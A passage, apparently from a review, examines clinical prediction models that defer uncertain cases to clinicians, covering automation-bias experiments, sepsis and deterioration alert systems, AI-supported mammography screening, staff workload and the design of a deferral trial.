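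Yang and colleagues' most striking example is an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system. Its AUROC was 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Excluding predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment lowered it to 0.47, no better than guessing. In a similar test, an updated version's AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, so the problem does not affect every model equally. Yang and colleagues also caution that the size of such a drop does not measure how much a model relies on doctors' judgment, because excluding predictions changes the mix of patients.

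A model that relies on such traces can make the same mistake as the doctors. Suppose nobody suspects an infection in a patient who is about to get worse. No one orders cultures or a lactate test, and the model treats the lack of tests as a sign of low risk. It is then confident in its prediction and does not defer, so it doesn't prompt a doctor to look again. Even if it did defer, the doctor would start with the same mistaken impression. A doctor who has noticed a change at the bedside but not yet ordered anything would not share the model's error, and deferral could help most in that case.

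### When a prediction of death makes itself true

Doctors can influence whether a patient dies, so death is a less suitable outcome for comparing them with models than it seems, even though nobody disputes whether it happened. O'Brien, writing in *Critical Care*, notes that doctors' predictions of death in the ICU strongly predict later withdrawal of mechanical ventilation. In the Chicago study, a quarter of the patients had an order not to resuscitate, and these patients accounted for 77% of the deaths. Many of them were dying anyway, so the figure does not show how many deaths resulted from limits on treatment.

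Withdrawing treatment from patients predicted to die can inflate a doctor's apparent accuracy. Suppose 100 deferred patients each have a 50% chance of dying if treatment continues, and a doctor who cannot tell which of them will die predicts death for 40. Staff then withdraw treatment from 20 of those 40.

| | Died | Survived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted to die, treatment withdrawn | 20 | 0 |
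| Predicted to die, treatment continued | 10 | 10 |
| Predicted to live | 30 | 30 |

The doctor is right about 60 patients, and 75% of the predictions of death come true. The sensitivity is 50% and the specificity 75%, which gives an AUROC of 0.63, close to the doctors' results in the Netherlands and Brazil. A model that has no information about which patients will stop receiving treatment would stay at 0.5. If a hospital trained a deferral rule on these results, the rule would favor the doctor, even though the doctor's judgment was no better than the model's.

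Doctors' influence on treatment cannot explain everything they get right. In Philadelphia, they had not predicted 40 of the 69 deaths in hospital, so their pessimism is unlikely to have caused most of those deaths. They also predicted death within six months better than death in hospital, although decisions in the ICU should affect the later outcome less. The students in the Dutch study are a partial check because they took no part in the patients' care and were told not to share their findings with staff. Their AUROC was 0.61, and the doctors' was 0.68. The gap could reflect the doctors' experience, their influence on treatment, or both. Cox and colleagues did not report how often staff withdrew care.

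Treatment can also make a good prediction look wrong. If a doctor recognizes that a deferred patient is likely to die, changes the treatment and saves the patient, the prediction of death counts as a false alarm. A hospital that compares its doctors with a model should therefore record when each prediction was made and when staff limited or changed a patient's treatment, and examine those patients separately.

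## How clinicians decide when told the model has abstained

Most estimates of what deferral would achieve take the decisions clinicians made without a model and count them as the team's answers on the deferred cases. The results for CoDoC and for sharing chest X-rays between a model and physicians both came from this method. It assumes that clinicians decide deferred cases exactly as they would if the hospital had no model.

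Pesenti and colleagues found that the mix of deferred cases can change people's accuracy. Telling clinicians that the model has deferred a case can change it too. In an earlier example, the model would have been wrong about 60 of 200 deferred patients, while clinicians with a 25% error rate were wrong about 50, so deferral prevented 10 errors. If being told about the deferral raises the clinicians' error rate to 32%, they are wrong about 64, and the hospital would have done better with the model's uncertain predictions. If it lowers their error rate to 18%, they are wrong about 36, and deferral prevents 24 errors.

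### Errors of commission and omission

The main reason to withhold doubtful predictions is automation bias, people's tendency to rely on a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a definition that covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong recommendation, as when a doctor prescribes antibiotics because a tool wrongly reports pneumonia. In an omission error, someone overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. Abstention should prevent commission errors, since the doctor has no wrong prediction to follow. It could still cause omission errors if doctors take the missing prediction to mean nothing is wrong.

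Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations reduce the harm of wrong predictions. Clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused each patient's respiratory failure. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, as mentioned earlier. Regulators had recommended that such tools include explanations, so half of the clinicians also received explanations based on the X-ray. Biased predictions still lowered these clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points, and the difference from the 11.3-point drop without explanations could be due to chance.

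### An experiment with 259 clinicians

A later preregistered experiment, first posted in August 2025 and since revised, tested whether withholding the wrong predictions works better. The 259 participants were mostly senior physicians at American university hospitals, along with physician assistants and nurse practitioners. They diagnosed and chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, again with pneumonia, heart failure and COPD as the possible causes. The researchers wrote 45 cases based on real patients, and at least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the correct diagnoses.

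Each participant judged nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 participants to see the model's score for all three conditions and 134 to see a deferral in place of any score where the model was mostly wrong. The model was mostly wrong on 28 of the 135 scores across the 45 cases.

Participants in the deferral group could not continue until they correctly answered a question about what a deferral meant. The correct answer was that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment.

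The table shows the results for the 28 conditions the model got wrong. A false negative is a needed treatment not given or a condition not diagnosed, and a false positive is an unneeded treatment given or a condition diagnosed that the patient doesn't have.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment, false negatives | 31% | 41% | 42% |
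| Treatment, false positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnosis, false negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnosis, false positives | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its level without AI. But clinicians left out needed treatments as often as when they saw wrong predictions, and significantly more often than without AI. Overall treatment accuracy was 55% with deferral and 62% without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

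For diagnoses, the clinicians seem to have become more reluctant to say that a condition was present. They missed more real conditions and reported fewer false ones, which left their accuracy almost unchanged. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% and missed treatments from 31% to 42%, which the paper reports as relative increases of 18% and 35%. Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant.

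Accuracy understates the problem if missed treatments do more harm than unnecessary ones. Suppose 100 patients need a treatment and another 100 do not, and that an unnecessary treatment counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed one as 10. With the error rates in the table, the total harm is 350 units without AI, 465 with wrong predictions and 461 with deferral, so by this measure abstaining was hardly better than showing clinicians wrong predictions.

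### Why a real confidence score would probably do worse

The researchers used the known answers to decide which predictions to withhold, so they could study the clinicians' reactions separately from the quality of the abstention rule. Only about a tenth of the withheld predictions were correct. A hospital would not know the answers in advance and would have to rely on a confidence score, and Lechuga López and colleagues found that such scores can be high for wrong predictions and low for right ones.

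Abstaining can also deprive clinicians of correct predictions, which improve their treatment choices. On the 107 predictions that the model got mostly right, clinicians chose the correct treatment 76% of the time without AI and 81% to 83% of the time with it. Showing correct predictions therefore raised accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, while withholding wrong ones raised it by 5. If clinicians decide as they would without AI when the model abstains, abstaining raises treatment accuracy only when at least 50% to 60% of the withheld predictions are wrong.

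The confidence thresholds in the previous section did not reach that 50% to 60%. In Farzaneh and colleagues' chest X-ray study, the model was wrong on 40% of the images it was uncertain about. The AI agent that Bao and colleagues tested was wrong on 24% of the diagnoses its threshold flagged. These were different tasks, and the 50% to 60% is a rough estimate from one experiment. Still, a hospital should find out how many of the predictions it plans to withhold are wrong.

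Deferral did not make clinicians distrust the predictions they still saw. Most of those predictions were correct, and on these cases the deferral group chose the right treatment 83% of the time, compared with 81% for the group that saw every prediction.

### Training, experience and possible explanations

The researchers also compared participants by medical training and by whether they had used a decision support tool in practice. They did not test the differences for statistical significance because the groups were too small for reliable comparisons.

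| Participants | Treatment accuracy: no AI, wrong prediction, withheld | False negatives: no AI, withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians (191) | 62%, 52%, 54% | 32%, 43% |
| Physician assistants and nurse practitioners (66) | 66%, 48%, 61% | 31%, 41% |
| Had used such a tool (78) | 61%, 52%, 61% | 35%, 37% |
| Had not (181) | 64%, 52%, 55% | 30%, 43% |

Missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both professional groups. They rose much less among clinicians who had used decision support before, who may have learned what a deferral means. But these clinicians were also older, more likely to be male and more likely to be physicians, and they missed more treatments to begin with.

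The researchers suggest two explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may take a deferral as a sign that the patient does not have the condition, even after confirming that it does not mean this. Or they may give more weight to the conditions for which they can see a score, because these come to mind more easily. If the second explanation is right, a model that predicts only death would lead to fewer missed treatments than a screen that shows the risks of sepsis, kidney failure and death side by side and leaves one blank.

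Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model abstained (1.27 on a four-point scale) than without AI (1.17). They apparently noticed the difficulty but still missed treatments.

The study used written cases of one illness, and nearly all the participants worked in general hospital medicine. They did not predict death or decide who needed an ICU bed. Everyone first judged the cases without AI, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with unaided decisions. These effects could not easily explain the difference between the two AI groups, because both followed the same order.

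### A deferral message that helped

People can also do better when they know a model has abstained. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each participant judged 80 photographs, without being told that an AI model had deferred all 80. The photographs came with one of four messages, which varied in whether they mentioned the deferral and whether they gave the model's prediction.

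| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% correct | about 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

The right-hand column is calculated from the paper's averages. Telling participants that the model had deferred, without showing them its prediction, raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues think participants realized that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but the study did not measure effort or time.

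Showing the prediction lowered accuracy. When the deferral was not mentioned, a correct prediction raised participants' accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Participants already tended to agree with the model on photographs it got right, so they had fewer mistakes to fix when shown a correct prediction. They also followed the model more often when they were unsure of their own answers.

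This result counts against the proposal by Kompa and colleagues to keep displaying a model's output, with a warning, after the model abstains. Participants who saw both the warning and the prediction were about three points less accurate than those who saw only the warning. The size of the effect depends on the photographs, which Bondi and colleagues chose so that the model was right exactly half the time. Across all the photographs it deferred, the model was right about 58% of the time.

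Several differences could explain why a deferral message helped in this experiment but led clinicians to miss treatments:

- Each photograph had one question and one possible prediction. The clinicians saw scores for some conditions and a deferral for others, so they could compare the two.
- Looking longer at a photograph can reveal a hidden animal. Rereading a short written case may not reveal anything new.
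- Bondi and colleagues focus on overall accuracy. If the message had made people report fewer animals, their figures might not have shown it, just as the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy barely changed while their errors did.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for other tasks or for experts. Two wildlife specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew the model had deferred, but the other effects differed.

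An ICU model that predicts only death has a single output, as in the wildlife task. But an ICU doctor can examine the patient again or order a test, which neither group could do. If the abstention message prompts the doctor to do either, it could help more than it did in either experiment.

### Imperfect advice in complex sepsis cases

In both experiments, people decided worse when they saw predictions that were often wrong. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues did not find this among physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (October 2026), even though the advice was usually worse than the physicians' own decisions. The system they studied advises on intravenous fluids and on vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It finds the 100 most similar past cases in MIMIC-IV and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate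 among them.

They first estimated how 6,928 other MIMIC-IV patients would have done under the system's advice, giving more weight to records in which doctors had happened to do what it recommended. The resulting score combines survival with changes in SOFA. On this measure, the system did better than the doctors by 2.97 points overall, but the advantage disappeared in complex cases:

| Type of complex case | System's score minus doctors' score |
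| --- | --- |
| Plausible treatments differ widely | −1.43 |
| Many plausible treatments | −1.70 |
| Abnormal results in at least five of eight groups of measurements | −2.98 |
| High SOFA total | +2.37 |

None of these four differences was statistically significant on its own. But relative to the doctors, the system did significantly worse in cases where treatments differed widely or many results were abnormal than in the remaining cases. A high SOFA total made little difference, which again suggests that severely ill patients are not necessarily harder cases for a model.

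A hospital might well want the system to abstain in complex cases. Sivaraman and colleagues tested what happens when physicians see weak advice in such cases anyway. They gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six complex cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments that a panel of five specialists had rated in advance. Each physician decided one randomly chosen case without advice and the others with one of three types of advice, assigned at random. The last column gives an estimate of how often physicians would have chosen a top-rated treatment if they had always followed the advice.

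| Advice | Chose a top-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.1% | not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. Neither group did significantly better or worse than physicians who had no advice, so the rise from 47.1% to 56.3% could be due to chance. But physicians given weak advice still clearly did better than the advice itself.

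The physicians showed some automation bias. Those given a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for those deciding without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. But when the advice was poor, they also seemed more likely to choose a treatment one step away from it, for example by accepting the advice on fluids but changing the vasopressors. These nearby treatments were top-rated much more often than treatments further away.

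Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and think the recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the case. Seven physicians, five of whom had seen a single recommendation, wrote that the advice had made them think harder. One felt as if someone was watching and judging the decision. Several of those who saw multiple options were frustrated or confused when the options contradicted each other.

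The study used only six cases, so nearby treatments may have succeeded partly because of where the best treatments happened to lie. It also relied on specialists' ratings rather than patient outcomes, and it did not tell any group of physicians that the system had abstained. It therefore cannot show whether abstaining would have been better or worse than giving weak advice. But it shows that the expected quality of a model's advice poorly predicts what doctors will do with it.

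Clinicians may find advice easier to adapt when they can partly agree with it. A doctor who thinks a displayed 60% risk of death is too high can settle on 45%, but can only accept or reject the prediction "dies". If the sepsis result carries over to prognosis, it supports showing risk estimates more than yes-or-no predictions.

### Training, message wording and silent withholding

*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an overview of published reviews, found that the reviews mostly recommend remedies for automation bias, such as training, transparency and human oversight, without assessing how well they work. The overview does mention an experiment on one remedy, designs that force people to think before they accept an AI's answer.

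The evidence on training is not encouraging. In the experiment by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course still reasoned worse when given flawed advice. All the clinicians in the deferral experiment had confirmed that they understood what a deferral meant, although longer training might have worked better.

Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital also warned clinicians beforehand not to rely on an AI system when its confidence was low. The 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on 200 MRI scans, with and without the system, whose confidence was displayed next to each diagnosis. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. But in 132 of the 290 errors they made with the AI, the clinician had been right without it and was wrong after seeing its incorrect diagnosis. Such errors were most common when the AI's confidence was low. The researchers interviewed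 20 of the clinicians, and all denied that the AI had misled them.

None of these studies compared how clinicians respond to different wordings of a deferral message. The paper on the deferral experiment suggests teaching clinicians to still consider the conditions on which a model abstains. A hospital could put this in the message, for example by replacing "no prediction" with "not assessed, please check for pneumonia", but it would need to test whether that reduces missed treatments.

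People may also respond differently to the same message. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an online experiment on personal finance, examines how people use the advice an AI adviser does give after they learn that it sometimes abstains. The paper argues that their response depends on how expert they believe they are, so an average effect does not adequately describe it.

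A hospital could instead withhold predictions without telling clinicians. The Peking University researchers estimated that errors would fall from 290 to 265 if the AI's diagnosis were hidden for the 16 scans on which it was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. They did not repeat the readings, but assumed that clinicians would give the same diagnoses as they had without AI. They also chose the scans using the same readings from which they calculated the benefit. The 16 scans account for 640 readings, so the reduction of 25 errors would disappear if hiding the diagnosis raised clinicians' error rate on them about four percentage points above their rate without AI.

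Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated silently withholding a model's doubtful predictions from emergency department staff. In predicting which patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would die or need intensive care within 24 hours, the staff's triage scores had an AUROC of 0.77 and the model had 0.87. Showing staff every prediction raised their simulated AUROC to 0.80, while withholding doubtful ones gave 0.77 to 0.78. Withholding predictions worked better than showing them all for predicting which patients would return within 30 days, a task where the staff's decisions were better than the model's.

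The simulation used fixed rules for when staff would accept a prediction. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how people interpret a missing alert. Staff might ignore a tool that only sometimes gives predictions, or trust the predictions they do see too much. In a system that sends alerts only for high-risk patients, they might mistake a withheld prediction for a sign of low risk. Brown and colleagues propose a trial that compares showing all predictions, withholding some and showing none.

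*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment on selective display in which Noti and Chen asked participants to estimate the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. The system showed its score only when it predicted the score would be more accurate than the participant's estimate, and this led to better predictions than always showing the score. Participants had already made an estimate, so they could fall back on it when the system showed nothing. ICU doctors could likewise record their estimate before seeing the model's, which would also give the hospital the data it needs to learn when the model should defer.

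## What deferral has done in real care and what it costs in staff time

No published trial appears to have measured what happens to patients when an ICU, emergency or ward model defers them to a clinician. The nearest case is a sepsis model in two San Diego emergency departments. It can abstain, and researchers compared deaths before and after its introduction, but staff received alerts only for high scores, not for abstentions. Outcome studies are scarce even for ordinary sepsis alerts. A review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, found that only three of 11 studies had measured clinical outcomes in real care.

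### COMPOSER, a sepsis model that abstains

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) explains how the San Diego model, COMPOSER, decides when to abstain. It compares each new set of patient data with two stored collections of past cases, one with sepsis and one without. If the new data do not fit well enough, the model outputs "indeterminate". COMPOSER therefore abstains on unfamiliar data, which is called novelty rejection, whereas CPMORS abstains on middling risks.

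In ICU data, COMPOSER marked 25% to 28% of predictions as indeterminate when the patient did not have sepsis, and 12% to 14% when sepsis was developing. At an outside hospital's ICU, it raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a plain neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about 21 a day instead of 142. Abstention cannot be credited with the whole reduction, because the plain network also lacked COMPOSER's method for handling missing data. Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one.

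*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis, 1,152 of whom arrived in the five months after the COMPOSER model went live. When a score passed the threshold, the nurse who opened the chart saw an alert and could notify a doctor. After the launch, 9.5% of patients died in hospital. A statistical model that accounted for earlier trends, the season and the mix of patients predicted 11.4%, so the estimated reduction is 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5).

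More than half of that reduction depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. Mortality was 10.3% before the launch, and a drop from there to 9.5% could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. It fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The comparison also covers the whole alert system, so it cannot show what abstaining contributed. Boussina and colleagues did not assess the effect on patients who turned out not to have sepsis, whom abstaining was supposed to spare from false alarms.

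A later version of COMPOSER passes uncertain cases to a language model instead of a clinician. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), the language model searches the notes for symptoms, and a separate calculation ranks the possible diagnoses. Staff get an alert about an uncertain case only if severe sepsis is among the top five diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. In 754 emergency visits in 2024, 58.2% of alerts were correct, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone, and sensitivity was 70.8% for both. The researchers measured accuracy, not patient outcomes. Still, a second automatic check could reduce how many cases need a clinician.

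### Alerts that send staff to high-risk patients

Other systems alert staff to patients who are probably in danger. TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) flags possible sepsis for a clinician to confirm. A 2022 study followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analyzed 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for severity, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

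Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study is better evidence about responding promptly than about having the system. Clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, and they may have responded fastest when the sepsis was obvious, or when the unit was quiet enough for patients to get better care anyway.

Nahass and colleagues (2026) studied a system that notifies a rapid response team, critical care staff who go to deteriorating patients elsewhere in the hospital. The system uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that combines 31 items from the patient's record. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and notifies the team on their mobile devices when the score passes 60. It sends no notification if the patient is already receiving ICU-level or comfort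 care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals. According to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after they introduced the system, and the risk-adjusted odds of death fell by 18%. Rapid response teams attended 37.5% of these hospital stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

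The unadjusted odds fell by about 24%, so part of the drop reflects differences between the patients before and after. The adjustment may also have missed some differences. Patients counted as high-risk if their score passed 60, so if training led staff to record more observations, the group may have come to include somewhat healthier patients. Pennic writes that the study proved the notifications reduced deaths, but the researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the notifications.

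Neither study tested deferral. Both systems direct staff to patients with a high predicted risk, while deferral directs them to patients whose risk the model can't estimate reliably. A rapid response team also brings critical care expertise to a ward that lacks it. A deferred ICU patient already has critical care staff nearby, so another review may add less.

The alert study with the strongest design randomized hospital units. NEJM Journal Watch reports that it covered 74 units and about 60,000 admissions, and that in-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the early warning system and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death per 250 patients. It appears to be the trial planned in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*. The CONCERN system looks for patterns in nurses' documentation that suggest they are watching a patient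 more closely. If this is the same trial, the benefit came partly from passing on what nurses already suspected, which a model that defers does not do.

### Breast screening

Researchers have tested the division of work between AI and clinicians most thoroughly in breast screening. Leibig and colleagues (2022) studied deferral specifically, using past German mammograms. Their model decided the cases it was confident about and left the rest to a radiologist. In one configuration, it would have decided 63% of the examinations, with sensitivity 2.6 percentage points higher and specificity 1.0 point higher than a radiologist alone. As with CoDoC, these results come from combining old readings, and the model did not affect any patient's care.

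MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial, used AI in women's actual care. In standard screening there, two radiologists read each mammogram. Lund University explains that in the trial, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the AI also marked suspicious findings. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis found a 44% reduction in reading workload.

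The latest results cover cancers that appeared between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these for 105,934 randomized women, 19 of whom they excluded:

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
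| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore met its goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but did not establish a reduction. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant.

MASAI does not show that a model can safely decide cases alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram. The risk score measured the risk of cancer, not the AI's uncertainty. The AI also marked suspicious findings, so the trial cannot separate the effect of those marks from the effect of choosing who gets a second reading.

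The mammography results would be hard to apply to an ICU. A mammogram doesn't change overnight, so it can wait for a rested radiologist. An ICU patient may need a decision within minutes, and the data behind a deferral may be out of date by the time a doctor arrives. Swedish screening already used two readings of each mammogram, so AI could save one of them. ICUs have no routine second reading of a risk estimate, so each deferral adds work.

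Answers are also easier to check in screening than in an ICU. If a woman with a clear result later develops cancer, she may have needed another look, and the original reading did not cause the cancer. In an ICU, a review can change the treatment, and so change the outcome used to judge the review.

### Ninety-six requests a day

An ICU with 20 beds that scores each patient hourly makes 480 predictions a day. If the model defers 20% of them, staff receive 96 requests for review. At five minutes each, these take eight hours of staff time a day. In the study by Bao and colleagues, clinicians needed a median of 3.4 minutes per prediction to read the record. At that rate, the 96 reviews would take more than five hours, not counting any bedside visits.

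Existing alert systems need clinicians' attention far less often. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 TREWS alerts over two years at five hospitals, or about nine per hospital per day. COMPOSER produced 1.65 alerts per nurse per month. In an ICU with one nurse for every two beds and two shifts a day, 96 requests come to almost five per nurse per shift.

The burden grows quickly as coverage falls:

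| Share of predictions deferred | Requests a day | Staff time at five minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 24 | 2 hours |
| 20% | 96 | 8 hours |
| 50% | 240 | 20 hours |
| 63% | 302 | 25 hours |

The last two rows use the shares that CPMORS deferred at 95% confidence in MIMIC-IV and eICU. But CPMORS makes only one prediction per patient, from the first day's data. If the average stay is four days, a 20-bed unit admits five patients a day, and deferring even 63% of them means only about three reviews a day. A model that scored patients every 15 minutes, as the Epic Deterioration Index does, would produce 384 review requests a day if it deferred 20% of its scores. How often a model scores patients can therefore affect the workload more than how often it defers.

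Low coverage can also remove the benefit of deferring. Suppose the model is wrong on 30% of its 96 least certain predictions and clinicians would be wrong on 20% of the same cases. Having clinicians review them prevents about 10 errors. If the hospital then lowers coverage to 50%, clinicians must review another 144 cases, on which they and the model each have a 12% error rate. These extra reviews take 12 hours and don't reduce the number of errors. If the rush also raises the clinicians' error rate by five percentage points on all 240 cases, they make 12 more errors, and the hospital ends up with more errors than if it had deferred no cases.

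### Repeated requests, nights and delay

Many of the 96 requests would concern the same patients. Four patients whose risk stays uncertain all day would account for all 96, and a doctor who has just examined one of these patients learns little from another request an hour later.

A pause between requests reduces their number. DIHI, an innovation group at Duke, describes a deterioration model that updates its prediction every 20 minutes but sends no further pages about a patient for six hours after the first. With the same pause, the four patients would generate 16 requests a day instead of 96. If predictions for 12 patients were each uncertain for eight hours in a row, the total would be 24. A patient could get worse during the pause, so a sharp rise in risk should end it early.

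Reviews take up more of each doctor's time at night, when fewer doctors are on duty. If 96 requests a day are spread evenly, four arrive each hour and take 20 minutes to review. Three doctors on a day shift would each spend about seven minutes of every hour on them, while a single night doctor would spend the full 20. If an emergency occupies that doctor for two hours, eight requests will be left waiting.

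Chow's rule can account for this with a higher penalty for deferring at night. In the earlier example, where a missed death has a penalty of 10 and a false alarm has a penalty of 1, raising the deferral penalty from 0.5 to 0.8 narrows the deferred band from 5–50% risk to 8–20%. Patients between 20% and 50% then get an immediate warning instead of waiting for a review.

Response times for TREWS alerts give some idea of the likely delays. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, clinicians entered an evaluation within one hour for 53% of alerts and within three hours for 73%. They never evaluated 11%. If they handled 96 deferrals the same way, about 45 would still be waiting when the model next scored the patient, and 11 would never be reviewed. TREWS alerts warn of possible sepsis, and staff may well respond more slowly to a message that the model is unsure.

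Delay matters most for patients the model would otherwise have flagged, such as the 217 MIMIC-IV patients who died after CPMORS deferred them. If a hospital replaces an immediate warning with a request for review, care for these patients slows unless someone responds quickly. Clinicians would add to the harm if they overlooked problems after a deferral, as happened in the experiment with written cases.

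### A trial of deferral

A trial would have to randomize whole ICUs, because doctors who see deferrals for some patients may treat their other patients differently. Units could switch between arms in random order, so that each also serves as its own comparison. Four arms would separate the main possibilities:

| Arm | What staff receive | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No model output | Care without the model |
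| 2 | A risk estimate for every patient | Whether showing risks helps |
| 3 | Risk estimates, with uncertain cases deferred to a named doctor | Whether deferral adds anything |
| 4 | A risk estimate for every patient, and as many requests for review as in arm 3, but for the patients at highest risk | Whether uncertainty is the right reason to ask for a review |

The fourth arm is necessary because extra attention from a doctor might help any patient who receives it. If arms 3 and 4 do equally well, the benefit comes from the reviews and not from choosing uncertain cases.

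The model should run in the background in every arm and store its outputs, including those that staff never see. Researchers can then compare the deferred patients in arm 3 with the patients in arms 1, 2 and 4 whom the model would have deferred. To keep the groups comparable, researchers should identify these patients from the first day's data, before any review has changed their treatment.

This comparison also reduces the size of the trial. Suppose the model defers a fifth of patients, and deferral lowers their mortality from 17% to 14% without affecting anyone else. In a unit with 10% mortality, the overall rate would fall by only 0.6 percentage points. Detecting that drop with 80% power would take about 38,000 patients per arm. Detecting the three-point drop among deferred patients would take about 2,300 deferred patients per arm, or about 11,400 patients per arm in total. Randomizing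 units instead of individuals increases both totals.

The main outcome for these patients could be death within 90 days, which would include deaths after an early discharge. For each deferral, the hospital would record the predicted risk, why the model abstained, when the request went out, who responded and when, and what they changed. The doctor would enter a risk estimate before seeing the model's. The analysis must include unanswered requests, because a system that works only when someone has time for it may fail on the busiest nights.

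Researchers must follow patients whose cases the model did not defer as closely as those whose cases it did. Among patients the model confidently rated as low-risk, they should count deaths, cardiac arrests, unplanned intubations and returns to the ICU within 48 hours, and compare the rates between arms. A higher rate in arm 3 would suggest that reviewing deferred cases drew staff away from other patients, or that doctors took the lack of a deferral as reassurance. Reviewers who do not know which arm a patient was in should judge whether staff could have noticed the deterioration earlier.

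The trial should also measure staff time directly, by observing a sample of day and night shifts. Time stamps in the record show when a doctor opened a chart, but not which patient had to wait.
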